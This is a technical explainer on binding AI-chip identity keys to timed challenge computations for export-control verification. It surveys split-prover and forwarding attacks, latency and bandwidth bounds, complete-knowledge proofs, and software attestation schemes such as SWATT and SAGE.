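# Binding a chip's identity key to a challenge computation so that the work cannot be done elsewhere

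## What a signed result does and does not prove

Binding an identity key to a challenge computation, or key binding, means designing a test that nobody can finish without repeatedly using a secret stored inside a particular chip. The test is a hard computation that one party sends to another to learn whether that chip is present and working. In the simple version, the chip uses its secret once, at the end, to sign the answer. The signature shows that somebody could use the secret, but the computation may have run on other hardware. Much of the current interest in key binding comes from export control. US lawmakers and chip makers want to confirm remotely where advanced AI chips are, and a chip's identity is much less useful for that if an owner can separate it from the chip's computing power.

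The verifier, for example a regulator or the chip's manufacturer, sends the challenge and judges the answer. The prover is the chip together with its owner's surrounding equipment. The owner runs the servers, network and software that carry messages to and from the chip, and the verifier sees only the messages that come out at the end. The challenge computation contains a fresh random value, and only the claimed hardware should be able to finish it before the deadline.

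### Keys, signatures and keyed functions

An identity key is a secret number, unique to one chip, that the chip uses to prove its identity. The key is stored in the root of trust, a small protected part of the chip that controls how the key is used. The chip's owner can request a signature from the root of trust but, if the protection holds, cannot read the key.

A random challenge, or nonce, is a number that the verifier picks for one exchange and never reuses. The prover cannot prepare an answer before the nonce arrives, and an old answer does not fit a new nonce.

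A digital signature uses a private key and a matching public key. The holder of the private key can sign a message, anyone with the public key can check the signature, and nobody without the private key can feasibly forge one. A chip's identity key is usually a private key of this kind. The manufacturer can issue a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.

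A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one shared secret. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two. MACs are usually much faster than signatures, but the verifier has to hold the secret too, or rely on someone who does.

A pseudorandom function takes a secret key *k* and an input *x* and returns a value F(*k*, *x*). Anyone with the key can compute it quickly. The outputs look random to anyone without the key, even someone who has seen the outputs for many other inputs. The practical way to learn F(*k*, *x*) for a new *x* is therefore to hold *k* or query a device that holds it. A signature certifies a result that already exists, whereas a pseudorandom function's output can be used to compute the result, and many key-binding designs depend on that difference.

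### Compute-then-sign

In compute-then-sign, a simple protocol, the chip uses its identity key only once, to sign the finished result. Before any challenge, the verifier gets the chip's public key from the manufacturer or from a certificate. An exchange then runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random value *r*, notes the time, and sends *r* with the description of a task *f*. The task might be a long series of matrix multiplications whose starting values come from *r*.
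2. The prover runs the task and obtains the result *y* = *f*(*r*).
3. The prover hands *r* and *y* to the root of trust, which signs the pair with the identity key and returns the signature *s*.
4. The prover sends *y* and *s* to the verifier.
5. The verifier notes the time again, checks *s* against the public key, checks that *y* is correct, and checks that the answer arrived before the deadline.

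If every check passes, the verifier knows that somebody had fast enough hardware and ran the task after step 1, because *y* depends on *r*. The verifier also knows that a device with the identity key signed the result. It does not know whether the device that produced *s* also produced *y*.

Commercial hardware produces similar signed reports. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes those made by the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip found in many ordinary computers. The TPM holds a key pair and has a certificate from its manufacturer that it is genuine. As software on the computer loads programs, it records their hashes, or short fingerprints, in protected registers on the TPM. When the verifier sends a nonce, the TPM signs it together with the contents of the registers. Such a signed report on a device's state is called an attestation. Makers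 of AI chips use attestation too. For example, NVIDIA offers monitoring software for its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do much of the world's AI computing. The software gathers evidence about the GPU and signs it using certificates on the device.

### The split prover

In a split prover, an owner combines device A, which holds a genuine identity key, with device B, a fast computer with no recognised identity. The owner passes the challenge to B, B computes *y*, and the owner gives *r* and *y* to A to sign. The verifier then receives a correct result with a valid signature.

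Tightening the checks in step 5 does little against this split between devices. The result is correct and the signature is genuine, so neither a more careful check of *y* nor a stronger signature scheme helps. A shorter deadline helps only slightly, because the split adds just one exchange of messages between B and A. That exchange takes well under a millisecond inside a building and a few tenths of a second between continents, while the computation may last for seconds or minutes. If B is a little faster than the claimed chip, its speed offsets the delay. Device A needs almost no computing power.

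An owner might want this because the genuine chip is busy with work the owner would rather not disclose, so spare hardware has to answer the challenges. Or the owner might have shipped the accelerators abroad and kept only the parts that hold the keys, which is possible where the key sits in a separable component. For example, an owner who had sold 900 of 1,000 accelerators but kept all 1,000 keys could use the remaining 100 to answer for the whole fleet, as long as the verifier never had more than 100 challenges open at once. Challenging all 1,000 at the same time would expose the shortage, unless the owner had bought or rented substitutes.

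### The cuckoo attack

Another attack keeps the key and the computation together but moves the whole exchange to a machine other than the one being checked. Parno named it the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own. In his example, a user, Alice, wants to know whether the computer in front of her is safe to use. Malware on that computer intercepts her request for an attestation and forwards it to a distant machine that the attacker physically controls. The distant machine has a real TPM and has loaded approved software, and it attests to both. The certificate also checks out, because it shows only that the key belongs to a genuine TPM, not which one. Alice concludes that her own computer is trustworthy and types in her secrets, which the malware sends to the attacker.

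One remedy is to know in advance which public key to expect. Parno considered printing a hash of the key on the computer's case, or having a third party certify which TPM belongs to which machine, though he thought a dedicated hardware port to the TPM would give the strongest security. For AI chips, a register linking serial numbers to public keys would partly solve the problem, because a signature from the wrong chip would no longer pass. But the register would not show where the right chip is, so a data centre in one country could still forward a challenge to the registered chip in another.

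A verifier can also demand a reply so fast that no signal could have gone far and come back, which cryptographers call distance bounding. Parno judged this infeasible for the TPMs of 2008. They took half a second or more to produce a signature, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times, and the time varied considerably from one TPM to the next.

Disconnecting a computer from the network does not ensure that a signed result came from a TPM. An attacker with physical possession of a TPM can extract its private key and give it to malware, along with the certificate and a list of approved register values. The malware can then imitate the TPM perfectly without a network connection. The TPM specification offered protection against software attacks but made no guarantee against determined hardware attacks. This limit matters more for AI chips than for a user who trusts herself to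 look after her own computer, because the owner of an AI chip has physical possession of it and may be the person the verifier suspects.

The split prover, the extracted key and the forwarded challenge can look identical to a verifier who checks only a result and a signature, but they require different defences.

| Case | Where the identity key is | What does the computing | Effect of key binding |
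|---|---|---|---|
| Split prover | Still in its own chip | Other hardware | The other hardware must consult the chip throughout the task |
| Extracted key | Copied out of its chip | Hardware that holds the copy | None: the copy works as well as the original |
| Forwarded challenge | In a complete genuine chip somewhere else | That same chip | None: the chip does the task as designed |

Key binding addresses the split prover. If the task contains many keyed steps, which can't be computed without the secret key, and each step needs the previous step's output, device B has to query device A and wait for a reply at each one. These waits can add up to a delay that the verifier can measure. Defending against key extraction requires tamper resistance in the root of trust, and defending against a forwarded challenge requires a check on identity or location. Successful key extraction is the most damaging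 of the three attacks because it also defeats any location check that relies on the same key.

### Why the question arises for AI chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers evade these controls. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the usual route, in which a shell company in an unrestricted country buys the chips and sends them on. It cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of export controls, has no reliable way to follow a chip after the first sale.

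Location verification is the main technical proposal for closing that gap. A server at a known place sends a nonce to the chip, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Signals travel at most 300 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a reply within 10 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found these delay-based methods the most promising. They are much less precise than GPS, but they are harder to falsify and precise enough for export control.

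Such a ping locates the device that signs. If a key-holding component stays in an approved data centre while the accelerator it came with runs somewhere else, the ping correctly locates the component but does not show where the accelerator is. With compute-then-sign, a prover split this way still passes when a challenge computation is added to the ping to test for computing power.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the available methods of location verification by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability in *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They concluded that a centralised ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, would be the most robust and feasible choice, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also warned that location verification has significant shortcomings that have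 received too little attention.

Representative Bill Huizenga and seven cosponsors from both parties introduced the proposal in the House as U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting NVIDIA chips to Chinese buyers.

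*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would also count. A chip could therefore satisfy the law without performing any computation for a verifier. The text would also require reports to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of spoofing. Key binding would fit better among the "enhanced" mechanisms, which Commerce would have two years to assess and up to two more to require, if it chose to do so.

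The Act was not yet law in early December 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it is one of three chip-security bills senators are considering for the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the first time for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), called this a significant endorsement of the measures that committee members want in the defence package.

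Industry has given conflicting accounts of whether the checks can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives told him privately that the company could implement the mandates. Newsroom America notes that they put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to a request for confirmation.

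NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service combines a monitoring program on the server with cryptographic attestation of the GPU. The service was optional when NVIDIA announced it in December 2025, but on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, newer companies that rent out AI computing, to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that it estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays. Attestation and delay measurements of this kind can tie a signature to a genuine chip and a rough position, but they do not show whether the chip's arithmetic units are working there.

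Future rules may rely more on chip identity. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU and a licence check before the chip could connect. An identity key could then determine whether a chip may run at all, and owners of unlicensed chips would have a direct reason to borrow a licensed chip's identity.

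## State the binding requirement and work out the time budget

Key binding holds when no arrangement can answer the challenge in time with the key and the computing far enough apart to add a measurable delay. Binding is therefore relative to a distance. The same test may catch an owner who keeps the keys in another country but miss one who keeps them in the next server, so a claim of binding should state the smallest separation the test detects.

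Such a test must meet two conditions. A genuine chip with its key in place must finish before the deadline almost every time. An owner who separates the key from the computation by at least the stated distance must almost always finish late, even with the fastest hardware and connections they could plausibly get.

### Modelling the key as a function

The timing argument requires only that a device can use the identity key but cannot copy it. The root of trust then acts as a pseudorandom function F(*x*), with the key fixed inside it. This model does not cover key extraction.

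The challenge is then a dependent chain, a series of steps in which each needs the output of the one before. It starts from the verifier's random value *x*₀, and each step computes

*x*ᵢ₊₁ = G(*x*ᵢ, F(*x*ᵢ))

where G is heavy work that suits an accelerator, such as matrix arithmetic. In a split prover, device A computes F and device B computes G.

F and G must each depend on the other's output. If each call to F took only the previous output of F as its input, device A could make all the calls by itself and send B the outputs in one batch, so separating the devices would add only one message. If all the inputs to F followed directly from *x*₀, device B could request every output at the start. The chain above prevents both shortcuts because A cannot make the next call to F until B has finished G, and B cannot finish G until A has replied.

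G also has to require enough computation to need the accelerator. If the small processor beside the key could compute G quickly, device A could run the whole chain alone, and a timely answer would not show that an accelerator was present.

### The delay from a dependent chain

Let *c* be the time to compute G once, *k* the time for one call to F, and *r* the round trip between A and B. (In these formulas *k* and *r* are times, not the secret key and the random challenge.) For *n* steps, a genuine chip needs

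*n*(*c* + *k*)

and a split prover with equally fast hardware needs

*n*(*c* + *k* + *r*).

The split prover therefore takes 1 + *r*/(*c* + *k*) times as long. The number of steps cancels out of this ratio. A longer chain increases the total delay, *nr*, which makes it easier to distinguish from variation in the verifier's network connection. A longer chain does not help with errors that grow with the length of the test, such as a wrong estimate of the genuine chip's speed.

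The table shows the times for a million steps with two illustrative values of *r*. Two machines in one data centre might have a round-trip time of 3 microseconds. Light can travel about 300 metres through optical fibre and back in that time, though much of a real delay comes from switches and software. A round trip of 30 milliseconds corresponds to about 3,000 kilometres of fibre each way.

| Time per step, *c* + *k* | Genuine chip | Split, *r* = 3 microseconds | Split, *r* = 30 milliseconds |
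|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 microseconds | 0.5 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 8.3 hours |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 seconds | 1,003 seconds | 8.6 hours |

The split prover inside the data centre takes seven times as long as the genuine chip with half-microsecond steps, but only 0.3% longer with one-millisecond steps, a difference that ordinary variation in a chip's clock speed could hide. The long-distance split is obvious at both step lengths, even with a much shorter chain. A thousand one-millisecond steps would take the genuine chip 1 second and the long-distance split prover 31 seconds.

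### A faster impostor

These comparisons assume that device B is only as fast as the genuine chip. If B is *v* times as fast, the split prover needs *n*(*c*/*v* + *k* + *r*). The time *k* does not shrink, because the call still runs in the genuine root of trust. The split prover matches the genuine chip when the computing time it saves at each step covers the round trip:

*c*(1 − 1/*v*) ≥ *r*

With *r* at 3 microseconds, B needs to be only 0.3% faster if *c* is 1 millisecond, 11% faster if *c* is 30 microseconds, and twice as fast if *c* is 6 microseconds. If *c* is less than 3 microseconds, no speed is enough, because the round trip takes longer than any computing time B could save. In the half-microsecond example, even an infinitely fast B would need more than 3 seconds to do what the genuine chip does in half a second.

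The computing time in each step should therefore be shorter than the shortest round trip that the test has to detect. The deadline also needs slack for timing noise, which tightens this rule a little. If the deadline is 20% longer than the genuine chip's normal time, *r* has to exceed *c* + 0.2(*c* + *k*).

Most timed cryptography has no such protection from fast hardware. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that if a puzzle takes honest users a certain time, it is prudent to assume that an adversary with better hardware or algorithms can solve it much faster. A chain with short steps needs no estimate of the adversary's computing speed, but it still needs an estimate of *r*. If an owner placed A and B side by side and cut the round trip from 3 microseconds to 0.5, the split time in the half-microsecond example would fall from 3.5 seconds to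 1.

### Parallel chains and the bandwidth bound

A single chain leaves most of an AI accelerator idle, because these chips get their speed from doing thousands of operations at once. To test the whole chip, a verifier would have it run many chains in parallel. But a split prover can then work on some chains while it waits on others.

Suppose a challenge has 10,000 chains, and the chip can work on 1,000 at a time. At 0.5 microseconds per step, the genuine chip needs 5 microseconds to advance every chain by one step. A split prover needs 3.5 microseconds to complete any one step, but it can compute steps of other chains while it waits for replies. It also advances every chain once in 5 microseconds, so the delay does not slow it down. Latency exposes the split only if the genuine chip can advance all the chains once in less than *c* + *k* + *r*, the time a split prover needs for one step.

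Even when the split prover can hide its waiting time, it must still move the data. If each of *P* chains uses *b* bytes of keyed output in every interval *t*, the link from A to B must carry *Pb*/*t* bytes per second. For 10,000 chains that each use 32 keyed bytes per microsecond, the link must carry 320 gigabytes per second (GB/s). If the inputs to F are also 32 bytes long, they need a similar capacity in the other direction.

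The next table compares that rate with current connections. PCI Express (PCIe) is the usual link between an accelerator and the rest of its server, and NVLink is NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. The capacities are nominal and apply in each direction.

| Connection from A to B | Capacity | Time to send one second's keyed data |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s | 5 seconds |
| 800-gigabit network port | 100 GB/s | 3.2 seconds |
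| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s | 2.5 seconds |
| NVLink, Blackwell GPUs | 900 GB/s | 0.36 seconds |
| NVLink, Rubin GPUs | 1,800 GB/s | 0.18 seconds |

Over PCIe or a single network port, the split prover falls behind by a factor of at least 2.5. Over NVLink it keeps up, and the verifier would need more than 28,000 such chains to fill the Blackwell connection. A device that can feed keyed data into NVLink at that rate is probably a GPU itself, which makes this gap less serious. The owner could still free a genuine GPU for other work by having its neighbour do the computing, but could not ship the GPU abroad and keep only a cheap key-holding part. The owner could also combine several network ports, so the verifier has to consider the combined capacity of the connections.

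Only bytes that B cannot produce count towards the bound. If the chip calls F once for 32 bytes and then stretches them to 1,000 with a public formula, A can send the 32 bytes and B can stretch them. A designer who counted all 1,000 bytes would overestimate the traffic about thirtyfold. The genuine chip also has to produce the keyed data as fast as it uses it. In this example, if each call returns 32 bytes, the chip has to call F 10 billion times per second, which is a heavy demand on a key circuit.

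### Frequent key use and large blocks of work

Short steps make a split easy to detect, but they suit AI accelerators poorly because these chips do most of their useful work in large matrix multiplications. Multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 1.1 trillion operations, or 1.1 milliseconds on a chip that performs 1,000 trillion per second. If a chain used this multiplication as G, each step would take about a millisecond, which is too long to expose a split inside a data centre. In 0.3 microseconds the same chip could perform at most 300 million operations, enough to multiply two matrices of about 530 × 530, and only if all its parts could start and finish together in that time.

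The genuine chip makes *q* = 1/(*c* + *k*) dependent keyed calls per second, so the split prover takes 1 + *qr* times as long. With a 3-microsecond round trip, slowing the split prover by 10% requires the chip to make about 33,000 calls per second, or one every 30 microseconds. That leaves time for up to 30 billion operations between calls, a reasonable block of real work. However, a device B that was 11% faster would cancel the delay, and successive generations of AI chips often differ by much more.

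The heavy task itself has to use the key. If a fast keyed chain runs beside a separate heavy task, the owner can leave the chain on device A and send the heavy task to device B, because neither has to wait for the other.

How often the chip must use its key depends on the threat. A regulator may worry mainly that an owner has exported the accelerators and kept the keys at home. A round trip between the two is likely to take many milliseconds, so ordinary matrix multiplications with about a thousand key calls per second would expose the split, however fast the hardware abroad is. Detecting a split between neighbouring servers takes hundreds of times as many calls. The designer then has to use the key inside each block of work, for instance when the chip reads its memory, so the test will look less like normal AI computing.

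### Individual cryptography and complete knowledge

Cryptographers have studied the related problem of showing that one party holds a whole secret in readable form. An ordinary proof of knowledge does not show this. Several parties can each hold a share of the secret and produce the proof together through multiparty computation, a way to compute on secret data without revealing it to any participant. The secret can also sit in an enclave, a protected area of a processor that allows only approved uses of the secret.

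Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej (2023) introduced individual cryptography to rule out such arrangements. They call an algorithm individual if, in every implementation, some single user fully knows the secrets it uses. Their model assumes that parties who do not trust one another can jointly compute a few hashes but cannot compute a massive number quickly, because common hash functions lack the algebraic structure that joint computation could exploit. A single machine that knows the secret can do the same work efficiently. IDEAS NCBR (2023), the Polish research centre where two of the three authors worked, suggested that the idea could stop people from sharing subscriptions. It acknowledged that an average user would for now need special equipment such as a Bitcoin miner.

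Kelkar, Babel and colleagues independently developed a similar notion in *Complete Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a voter creates her voting key in an enclave that will sign a ballot only for a particular candidate. She can prove that she knows the key in the usual sense, but she cannot vote for anyone else, so she can sell a briber an enforceable promise of her vote. A proof of complete knowledge is meant to show that nothing restricts her use of the key.

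Their definition extends an ordinary proof by requiring the prover to use a special piece of hardware, called the resource, and letting an eavesdropper read everything that goes into it. The main security condition, forced revelation, requires that, for any practical hardware with which a prover could finish within the time limit, the probability that the verifier accepts exceeds the probability that the eavesdropper obtains the secret by at most a negligible amount. If the proof succeeds, the secret has therefore almost certainly been readable somewhere.

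One of the two constructions uses an enclave as the resource. The user gives the secret to an approved program, which attests to receiving it. This works only if nobody can run one enclave inside another. Otherwise, the outer enclave could pass the secret to the inner one without revealing it.

The other construction uses a Bitcoin-mining chip, which computes hashes very fast and accepts only unencrypted inputs. In each round:

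1. The prover sends a commitment, the opening message of a proof that it knows the secret.
2. The verifier returns a fresh random value and starts the clock.
3. The prover derives a question from the random value, uses the secret to compute the response, and puts the response into a puzzle for the mining chip.
4. The chip tries a limited range of numbers in search of one that gives the puzzle an unusually low hash. It usually fails, so the prover has to derive another question and compute another response.
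5. When the chip succeeds, the prover sends the solution, and the verifier checks the response, the hash and the time.

Anyone with two responses to different questions under the same commitment can calculate the secret. Someone who watches the chip's input will probably see two such responses, while the verifier sees only one and learns nothing about the secret.

The time limit works because mining chips are much faster than the processors that contain enclaves. Kelkar and colleagues compared a 2022 mining chip that computes 154 trillion hashes per second with a processor that computes about 72 million, which makes the chip roughly two million times faster. Even a network of 10,000 such processors would be about 200 times slower than the chip. They calculated that with eight five-second rounds, of which the prover has to win more than half, the honest prover's chance of failing and the network's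 chance of succeeding would each be less than one in a million. They also built a working version around an old miner that cost about $100, using twelve 12-second rounds and accepting somewhat higher error rates.

Their prototype faced a milder version of the conflict between using the key often and computing in large blocks. Each new response has to go into a new puzzle, and loading puzzles into the miner takes time, so they used a new response only every 0.08 seconds, or about 150 per round. That is enough to reveal a secret, since an eavesdropper needs only two responses. A test that relied on the round trip would need far more calls, because at 12.5 per second, a 3-microsecond round trip would add less than 0.004% to the total time.

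### Which assumptions carry over to a key its owner cannot read

A proof of complete knowledge ensures that someone outside the protected hardware can read the key. Key binding needs the opposite, because an identity key is useful only while its owner can't read it. A chip that ran the mining protocol with its identity key would probably reveal the key to its owner, who could then copy it. For key binding, the owner should be able to watch every input and output of the keyed computation without learning the key, which a pseudorandom function allows.

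The general form of the definition does carry over. Kelkar and colleagues set a time limit, specify which hardware an honest prover may use and which hardware could exist in practice, bound the chance of error on both sides, and use repeated rounds to make errors rarer. A designer of a key-binding test can do all of this. The guarantee also has a similar limit. A proof of complete knowledge shows that whoever can watch the resource could learn the secret, but that party may not be the prover. A bound challenge likewise does not show where the key and the hardware were or who controlled them.

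The mining protocol remains secure against 10,000 processors because it starts with a two-million-fold speed advantage. A test of an AI chip has no such advantage, because an owner trying to pass it would use another AI chip, perhaps a newer and faster one. The verifier therefore has to rely on the communication delay.

A key-binding test also cannot rely on the machines having to keep data secret from each other. Multiparty computation is slow partly because its participants have to hide their data from one another. In the mining protocol, a cheater could send each response to a different outside machine so that none received two, but this would fail if any two of those machines shared their responses. Devices A and B in a split prover have the same owner, so they can openly exchange all their data except the key. The only unavoidable overhead comes from the round trips and the bandwidth.

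Later work on complete knowledge also uses round trips. Mining is easy to divide among many machines, so the security of the original protocol depends on how many machines the adversary has. Kelkar and colleagues considered replacing the hashes with a sequential computation but found this tricky, because an enclave might compute the early values that involve the secret and leave the rest to fast ordinary hardware. *SPoCK* (D'Antona, Hoffmann and Pietrzak, 2026) builds a sequential version by embedding the earlier proof in a proof of sequential work, which shows that the prover performed a long series of steps one after another. This gives meaningful security with far fewer hashes, especially against multiparty computation, where the number of communication rounds is a major bottleneck. Honest users could potentially run it on standard hardware. Of the published schemes described here, it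 is the closest to a dependent chain of keyed steps, although it has the opposite aim of showing that someone can read the secret.

Both kinds of scheme also assume that nobody can split the basic operation into a part that needs the secret and a larger part that does not. *On the Pitfalls of Modeling Individual Knowledge* (Ciszewski, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2025) showed that this assumption can fail, demonstrating practical attacks on the mining protocol and on an earlier scheme by other researchers. The security arguments had treated a hash of a long message as indivisible, but real hash functions process long messages piece by piece, so a cheater can do part of the work separately. The paper also proposed modified versions that do not depend on the assumption.

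A key-binding test can fail in a similar way if G does not need the keyed value from the start. Suppose G takes 10 microseconds but uses F(*x*ᵢ) only in the last microsecond. Device B can send *x*ᵢ to device A at the start of the step and work on the first 9 microseconds of G while it waits. If the round trip takes 3 microseconds and the key operation is fast, the reply arrives well before B needs it. The split prover then finishes as quickly as a genuine chip, even though every step uses the key and depends on the previous step.

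## Start from a timed checksum over the chip's memory

Software attestation checks the contents of a device's memory without relying on any secret in the device. The verifier asks for a checksum of the memory and sets a time limit too short for any extra work. The checksum is computed as a dependent chain, with a memory read in place of the keyed call F. Researchers have built and attacked such tests on ordinary processors since 2003, and *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to an NVIDIA GPU.

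### How the checksum works

Suppose that malicious code has changed part of a device's memory and is designed to hide the change. The verifier has a copy of what the memory should contain and runs the following test.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random seed, sends it to the device and starts a clock.
2. The device uses the seed to begin a pseudorandom walk, a series of reads from addresses that look random but that anyone with the seed and the memory contents can reproduce.
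3. After each read, the device mixes the word it found into a running checksum, and the checksum helps to choose the next address.
4. After a fixed number of reads, the device returns the checksum.
5. The verifier stops the clock and compares the answer with a checksum computed from its own copy.

In pseudocode, with *M* words of memory and *N* reads:

```
checksum(seed, N):
    C = seed
    R = seed
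    repeat N times:
        R = next_random(R)
        address = (R + C) mod M
        C = rotate(C + (memory[address] xor R))
    return C
```

Since each address depends on C, the device cannot compute the next address until it finishes the current read. The random number R keeps the sequence of addresses from falling into a short loop. The memory under test includes the checksum program itself.

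Malicious code can forge the answer by keeping the original words somewhere else and redirecting any read of a changed word. But it cannot predict which reads those will be, so it has to test every address. If one pass of the original loop takes 20 clock cycles and the test adds 2, the forgery is 10% slower, however many reads there are.

The walk can miss a word. The chance that *N* random reads all miss a particular word is (1 − 1/*M*)^*N*, or about e^(−*N*/*M*). An average of ten reads per word brings this chance below 0.005%.

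The time limit is meaningful only if the verifier knows the exact hardware and its clock speed, and if nobody can write a faster version of the loop. The device must also have no outside help during the test, because a faster computer that received the seed could compute the correct checksum over a clean copy of the memory and send back the answer.

### Genuinity, SWATT and Pioneer

In *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, Kennell and Jamieson (2003) set out to test a computer's processor and software together. In their example, Alice runs a file server and must decide whether to admit several hundred borrowed computers that she has no time to visit. She wants to know that each one is a real computer running the approved operating-system kernel, because a simulator could run the same kernel while its owner spied on the data inside. Kennell and Jamieson remarked that Alice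 could not learn how the machines would behave from knowing their identity, so their test does not try to establish it.

The checksum covered the memory contents and a side effect of the processor's work. A processor keeps recent translations from virtual to physical addresses in a small table called the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When a read needs a translation that is not in the table, a hardware counter can record a miss. The test added each memory word to a running sum, then combined the miss count with the sum by exclusive-or. Mixing addition and exclusive-or stopped an attacker from computing the memory and TLB parts separately. The test also mapped each physical page to several places in a much larger virtual region, which made the pass through memory longer and harder to simulate.

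A real processor updates its TLB automatically, while a simulator must compute every change in software. According to Kennell and Jamieson, even fast simulators were typically at least ten times slower than real computers, so a time limit could exclude them. The test needed no extra hardware and worked on consumer-grade machines.

Shankar, Chew and Tygar replied in 2004 with a working "substitution attack" on Genuinity and argued that such schemes were impractical and unlikely to succeed without trusted hardware. A tenfold margin over simulators does not imply a similar margin over altered code on a real processor, where the TLB runs at full speed. In *A practical method for authentication of remote computer systems* (2008), Kennell himself examined the deficiencies of the software procedure and gave them as the reason for developing a hardware version.

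Arvind Seshadri, Adrian Perrig and others published SWATT in 2004 as a test for embedded devices, the small computers inside other equipment. It used the pseudorandom walk and timing to expose the forgery described above, in which malicious code checks every read and substitutes the expected contents. Ivanov and colleagues point out that SWATT takes prohibitively long on a machine with a large memory because it covers the entire memory.

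*Pioneer* (Seshadri, Luk and colleagues, 2005) checks much less. Its checksum covers a small verification program, which then sets up a protected environment in which other code can run. *Pioneer* implements this on an Intel Pentium IV Xeon without security hardware, and uses it to build a detector for rootkits, malware that hides inside an operating system. However, the checksum is closely tied to one processor design. Moving to another processor means finding the fastest possible loop again, and it is difficult to prove that any loop is the fastest.

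### Which assumptions failed

Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked SWATT and a related family of schemes called ICE, and carried out all their attacks on commodity sensors. They also presented two generic attacks.

One attack uses a return-oriented rootkit, which chains together fragments of the device's legitimate code. The chain is specified by a list of addresses that can be stored in data memory, so a checksum over program memory alone does not detect it. This breaks the assumption that malicious behaviour requires a change to the memory under test.

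The other generic attack compresses the legitimate code to make room for malicious code, then decompresses it when the checksum reads it. This defeats schemes that assume a full memory has no free space. Castelluccia and colleagues argued that the schemes would be difficult to fix. The designers disputed some of these findings, but later tests are designed to leave less to compress. SAGE, for example, fills the unused part of its checked region with pseudorandom values.

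Armknecht and colleagues published a general framework for software attestation in 2013. *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (Doku and Dinda, 2025) summarises the framework's precise conditions for provable security. The memory must be incompressible, so that an attacker who discards part of it cannot rebuild that part from the rest. The proof models the basic operations as oracles, ideal functions whose output nobody can learn without querying them. Time bounds must ensure that an attacker who does more work than the honest device misses the deadline. The oracle condition is hard to meet in practice, because a checksum has to use very fast instructions to leave an attacker no spare time, and sequences of simple instructions often have shortcuts.

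Virgil Gligor and Maverick Woo took a different approach in 2019, with a checksum whose minimum cost they could prove. It treats the memory words *v*₀ to *v*_d as the coefficients of a polynomial, after combining each with a value *s*ᵢ derived from *k* random numbers:

H(*v*) = Σ (*v*ᵢ ⊕ *s*ᵢ) *x*ⁱ mod *p*

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, *x* is a random point and *p* is a prime. In their model of a computer, any program that returns the right answer needs at least *k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* clock cycles, except with probability at most 3/*p*. This bound holds however clever the attacker is, but depends on the model's assumptions about how long each instruction takes.

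Doku and Dinda built a working version on a RockPro64, a small computer with an Arm Cortex-A53 processor. It scans 192 kilobytes of fast on-chip memory 500 times in about 10 seconds. Malware must be stored somewhere during the test, and any part that does not fit in the fast memory must move to slower memory and back on every pass. Moving *S* bytes per pass over a connection that carries *B* bytes per second adds at least *PS*/*B* seconds over *P* passes. Doku and Dinda report that the prototype reliably detects malware consisting of a single instruction.

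The guarantee depends on physical control of the device being tested, but not on secrets or the attacker's computing power. It requires a tamper-proof timing device on a direct link, a fixed processor clock and hardware that the attacker cannot modify. The person running the test also physically has the device, unlike the verifier of an AI chip.

### How SAGE fills a GPU

A GPU is harder to test than a single processor core because its arithmetic units run in parallel, and any idle one could do an attacker's extra work without delaying the checksum. SAGE therefore tries to keep them all busy. Ivanov and colleagues designed it for NVIDIA's A100, which has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), each a cluster of arithmetic units with its own registers and scheduler.

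Each SM runs two blocks of 1,024 threads, and each thread gets 32 registers. Together, the threads use all 65,536 registers in the SM. Malicious code that needs another register has to move values into shared memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

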